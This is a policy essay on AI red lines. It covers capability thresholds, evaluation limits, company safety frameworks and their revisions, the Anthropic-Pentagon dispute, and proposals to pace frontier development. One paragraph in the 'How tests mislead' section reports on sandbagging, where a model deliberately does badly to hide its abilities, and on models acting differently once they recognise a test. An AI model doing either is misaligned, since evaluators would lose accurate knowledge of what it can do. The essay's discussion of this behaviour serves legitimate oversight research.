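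Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Later tests by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, support this expectation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The same models were very good at programming. A red line based on programming scores would therefore be easy to check but would leave out the ability to come up with good research ideas, which self-improvement may depend on.

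Other interviewees objected to enforcement or timing. One called verification "a nightmare", and another said that a line drawn early could block useful work, while one drawn late would be no use when it was needed. A third, who had left a leading company, described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This description is close to the argument for focal points, because rivals who don't trust each other's judgement can still agree on a crude rule.

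Almost all of them favoured some kind of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal connections or recommendations, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. They spoke more than a year before the strongest models of late 2026 appeared, and some may have changed their minds since.

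Transparency has its own problems, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave METR unusually good access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research.

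If a treaty had required developers to stop when progress reached twice its earlier rate, Anthropic could, by this estimate, have been well below the limit or well past it. Other governments would also have had to trust METR, because they couldn't see the evidence.

### How tests mislead

A model may be able to do more than evaluators find. AISI compared leading models using basic software with models of the same generation using the best tools that outsiders had built for them. In late 2024, the better tools raised success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%. A model can therefore be below a red line at release and above it six months later without being retrained. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back.

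Unlike warheads, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators worry most about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. AISI found that models could do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that had sandbagged unprompted and found none, though a few had noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is fairly reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search relied largely on models writing down their intentions, and AISI expects its detection methods to become less effective as models improve.

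Progress has also been so fast that tests go out of date soon after people build them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed new tasks because most of the old ones took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). At the current rate, time horizons would grow more than 300-fold in two and a half years, which is how long the first SALT negotiations took.

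AISI had a similar experience with cyberattacks. In April 2026 a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with strong security and no planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. AISI expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

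AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to break into the test network, while its successors succeeded on every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had their safeguards switched off, that no security staff were defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. These conditions made the test easier than breaking into a real company would be.

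For setting a limit, the size of the jump between models matters as much as the final score. Human-induced warming rises by about 0.03°C a year, so governments can anticipate reaching 1.5°C. But the success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so an evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no warning.

Careful evaluators can also disagree about the same model. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened" targets without help. After early tests, it said it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular tested the model in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December the same model got through AISI's hardened network every time. Both results can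 be true, because the targets were different and nobody has defined how much security makes a target hardened. But governments could cite whichever result supported their preferred position on whether the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold.

### Could one number stand for capability?

A time horizon is the most promising candidate so far. People understand hours as easily as degrees, and some lengths stand out, such as a working day of 8 hours, a working week of 40 and a working year of about 2,000. The measure is also already well known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use METR's time-horizon chart, but it also describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it.

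However, the figure depends on the success rate required. METR uses 50%, and requiring 80% would make the same model's horizon several times shorter. Most of the tasks involve software, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted, and may not extend to other areas. Measurement also gets more expensive as models improve, because evaluators have to time skilled people on longer tasks. Timing someone on a year-long task would take a year, and models would have improved by then.

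Composite indices average out some of the quirks of individual tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Its designers set the scale by assigning scores of 130 and 150 to two existing models. This is a legitimate way to set a scale, and Anders Celsius also used two convenient points. But a degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on his scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale, so nobody can say whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as one from 160 to 170.

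Lewis's objection is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving. It is less of a problem for a limit, which only requires people to tell whether a model is above or below it. A measure that only ranks models would be enough, as it is for a school that admits everyone above a certain mark.

The bigger weakness of an index is that it mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones. A model that excelled at mathematics might exceed the limit without threatening anybody, while a model that was good only at designing viruses might stay far below it. Developers could also stay under the limit by training a model to do badly on a few of the benchmarks.

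Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A test can't distinguish between leading models once they all get nearly everything right, so the index has to add new tests. Governments would then have to agree that a score of 170 on the new version meant the same as 170 on the old one.

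An AI capability score measures danger only indirectly, just as temperature is only an indirect measure of island flooding. Scientists understand how warming raises the sea, but the connection between an AI score and harm is still mostly guesswork. A single number would therefore work better as a trigger for closer examination than as the limit itself.

### Setting the line well short of danger

If tests are inaccurate and models improve quickly, the obvious precaution is to set the line low. How low depends on the size of the errors and how long governments need to respond.

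Suppose everyone agreed that the danger point was a time horizon of 2,000 hours, a year of human work. Suppose also that tests could understate a model's horizon by a factor of four, and that governments needed a year to act after a model crossed the red line. Horizons doubling every 3.6 months would grow about tenfold in that year, so the line would have to be 4 × 10 = 40 times below the danger point, at 50 hours. If governments could act within six months, the line could be at about 160 hours, roughly a month of work.

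The best public models were already at 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued, they would reach 50 hours in a little over three months and 160 hours in about nine. Under these assumptions, governments would have to agree almost immediately on a line that leaves a sensible margin.

A low line also makes agreement easier in one respect. Governments that place the danger point at 500, 2,000 or 10,000 hours could all accept a line at 50, because it is below all their estimates. Evaluators could check it with tasks that are safe to run, instead of trying to produce the behaviour they fear.

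But the first models to cross a red line set at a low level of capability will probably do no harm. For this reason, one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, and thought that stopping there could sacrifice a lot of useful progress. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where disaster began. This suggests that governments couldn't rely on fear of disaster to make each other stop at the line, and would need to expect a penalty for crossing it.

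With no agreed definition of a red line, researchers at Fudan University declared in December 2024 that AI had crossed one, using a definition that made it easy to cross. No government responded, and developers went on to release much stronger models. If people hear several times that a line has been crossed and nothing follows, they will have less reason to take notice when a model crosses a more dangerous one.

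A modest consequence would be easier to enforce than a ban. For example, governments could require outside testing when a model reached 50 hours and a pause of a few months when it reached 160. A false alarm would then only delay a developer, and a competitor would gain less by ignoring the threshold. The testing could also give governments better evidence of the level at which models become dangerous, if they shared the results with each other.

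## How AI companies have treated their own limits

The leading AI companies already have rules of this kind, called safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to set thresholds. Models have since reached several of the thresholds in these frameworks, which makes the frameworks the closest thing to a real-world test of AI red lines.

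### Have the companies chosen the same lines?

This table paraphrases the thresholds for three dangers. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. Google's are the levels that Google DeepMind (2025) defined more precisely in September 2025, before it added some lower "tracked" levels in April 2026.

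| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | High: meaningfully helps novices to make one | helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to severe harm |
| New biological or chemical weapons | can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Critical: helps an expert to develop one, or makes one without human help | no separate level |
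| Cyberattacks | none | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to severe harm |
| AI research | can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress | High: is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: is a superhuman researcher, or cuts the time for a new generation to a fifth | speeds up progress substantially, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

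The companies' limits are most alike for known biological weapons, where each describes a model that gives real help to non-experts, though none quantifies that help. They haven't converged on a limit for cyberattacks, since Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them.

For AI research, all three companies' limits include a model that could do all of the researchers' work. Full automation stands out, as zero does, because it is the end of a scale. The companies also want a warning before that point, but they chose different numbers for it. Anthropic's line is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. If models had been improving ninefold a year, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to reach it. OpenAI's Critical line is a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be past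 Anthropic's line but well short of OpenAI's.

Each company also judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* complains that Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### Biological risk in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. Separate AI systems screened users' questions and the model's answers for help with such weapons, and tighter security made it harder to steal the model. OpenAI took similar precautions in July for an agent that it treated as High risk, and Google added safeguards in August after a Gemini model set off an early warning.

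Three competitors had responded in much the same way within about three months, without a treaty and before anyone had proved that the models were dangerous. It helped that the response cost them little, because the filters blocked a narrow range of questions and the companies could keep selling their models to everybody else.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made its own standard slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal the model. Anthropic explains that the main danger was large numbers of people getting answers from an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but because the change came so close to the deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or relaxing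 it in order to meet it.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, allowed it to continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was High or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. The company tightened the model's isolation, encrypted saved copies and monitored its use of tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). At first, only selected testers would get its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the first model to reach the Critical level and the most capable the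 company had broadly deployed. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has a Critical rating.

This may not have breached the 2025 wording, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided what was adequate, and it had already finished the model when it did so. The framework led the company to warn the public early and restrict the riskiest functions, but it didn't work as a red line, because OpenAI released the model with more protection at a level once associated with stopping.

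### Anthropic's line at double speed

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research as then defined, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic 2026). It clarified the definition in April and changed it again in July.

In July, Anthropic changed what counts as a doubling. If AI tools double the speed of research while a shortage of data halves it, progress continues at its old rate and does not cross the threshold under the new definition. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate doesn't show that. But the new definition also allows AI to do much more of the research before the threshold applies.

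In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

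In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's range for the acceleration is so wide that a figure of 1.97 can't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic said in November that it did meet the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). By then, its policy required outside review of any heavily redacted risk report about such models but no longer required the company to stop.

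### How the companies rewrote their promises

Anthropic's original policy had been stricter. PC Gamer quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development in eight of twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

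AI companies' safety policies made exceptions early on for cases where rivals took fewer precautions. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

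On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed the general commitment to pause. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. The company still promises to delay a model past the AI research threshold in two situations:

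- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and no company knows much about all its rivals' safeguards. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It had always had that freedom, and the statement did not commit it to pausing.

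Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's reasoning about pausing alone may be right, but the company had known since 2023 that it had competitors. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, so it gave up the commitment before finding out what it would have lost by keeping it.

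### Why a limit that depends on rivals is hard to keep

Take two companies that would both prefer a joint pause to a race, but would each do badly by pausing alone.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two AI companies each promise to pause provided the other does, they can keep their promises by both pausing or by both continuing. Either outcome is an equilibrium, so the companies face a coordination game, and their promises don't determine which outcome will happen.

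With these payoffs, A should pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. A pause is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose A has four rivals, a pause is worthwhile only if all of them join in, and each is independently 80% likely to do so. The chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so A continues even though each rival would probably have paused.

A shared line would help because each company would know when the others expected it to stop, but the existing frameworks don't set one. A company following OpenAI's fivefold threshold could keep all its own promises and still look reckless to a company following Anthropic's twofold threshold. Secrecy makes this harder. Anthropic withheld evidence about its research speed from competitors, who would need that evidence to judge whether a joint pause should begin.

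This assumes that the companies really prefer a joint pause. If one would rather continue while the others stopped, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and conditional promises won't be enough without penalties. The companies' public statements fit a coordination game better, but investors who want the next model may not prefer a pause.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the week it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on the US military using its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", Tech Brew reported.

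The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Amodei replied that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. If both men meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier could forbid these uses than about what the military should do.

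Officials gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February, and threatened both to blacklist the company and to force it to hand over the technology (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the technology was a security risk and the second that it was too important to do without. Anthropic didn't give way. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products within six months, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this unprecedented for an American company.

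More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon's pressure worked only if each company feared the others would give in and none knew where the others stood. The letter was therefore an attempt to create common knowledge and turn one company's limit into an industry-wide one.

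On the day Anthropic was blacklisted, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but critics doubted that the contract secured them, according to Memorandum. The companies could describe limits of different strength in the same words because "mass" surveillance and "fully autonomous" weapons can be defined differently, and because a promise to follow the law forbids only what is already illegal.

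The dispute then moved to the courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the litigation is ongoing. Anthropic kept its limits but lost government work, and the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

The limits' simplicity probably made it easier to see what the companies were being asked to defend, but it can't account for all the support. A ban on machines that kill without a human decision is easy to understand, while few people could explain Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The limits were also already in place, so Anthropic only had to say no. Google employees had already protested against military work in 2018, and people with no view on autonomous weapons could object to the government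 punishing a company over a contract. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter about slowing AI development, even though the letter offered no simple line.

The use limit was also easier to keep than the promise to pause. Anthropic could honour it by refusing to sign a contract, and this kept its models out of work it objected to, whatever its rivals did. By its own reasoning, a pause would have achieved little unless its rivals paused too.

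### Limiting time instead of capability

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It didn't commit signatories to a particular speed. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who criticized the superintelligence statement, says that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

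Amodei called for slower development in September, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). On 30 November he proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

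A wait has little effect while each generation takes many months to build, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. It would matter much more if AI systems began to produce their successors in days. This table assumes that each generation needs the help of the one before and takes no time to build beyond the wait. The last column uses six generations, the number that Häggström (2026) assumes for a runaway process in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

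| Wait before a new model can help | Most generations in a year | Total delay over six generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | about a year |
| 90 days | 4 | about a year and a half |

Anthropic adopted the 14-day version for itself as an experiment that it might extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this version and Amodei's recommendation to competitive pressure. Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon, but later said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

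Anthropic made larger sacrifices elsewhere. It postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. So the company was still willing to delay models at its own discretion after giving up most of its obligation to do so.

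For the industry, Amodei also suggested either limiting the computing power used for AI research or blocking new models until adequate safeguards were ready. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer. This option closely resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that the law would apply to its American rivals too. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports much of the plan but objects that a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race.

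A waiting period has advantages as a focal point because days are easy to count, everyone can wait the same number, and nobody has to know where the danger point is. The proposal would be stronger with a single figure, since a range of 60 to 90 days makes it easy to argue that 45 would be enough, and Anthropic has already started at 14.

A time limit still requires a judgment about capability, because somebody has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and so start the time period. A developer could release many small improvements and say that none qualified. It could also dispute when training finished, since companies often keep adjusting a model after the main training run.

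Inspectors could check whether a company's researchers are using a new model early, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access, and Amodei wants the law to require similar arrangements elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm the date researchers started using a model without revealing how it worked. Confirming that date would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence METR needed to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.
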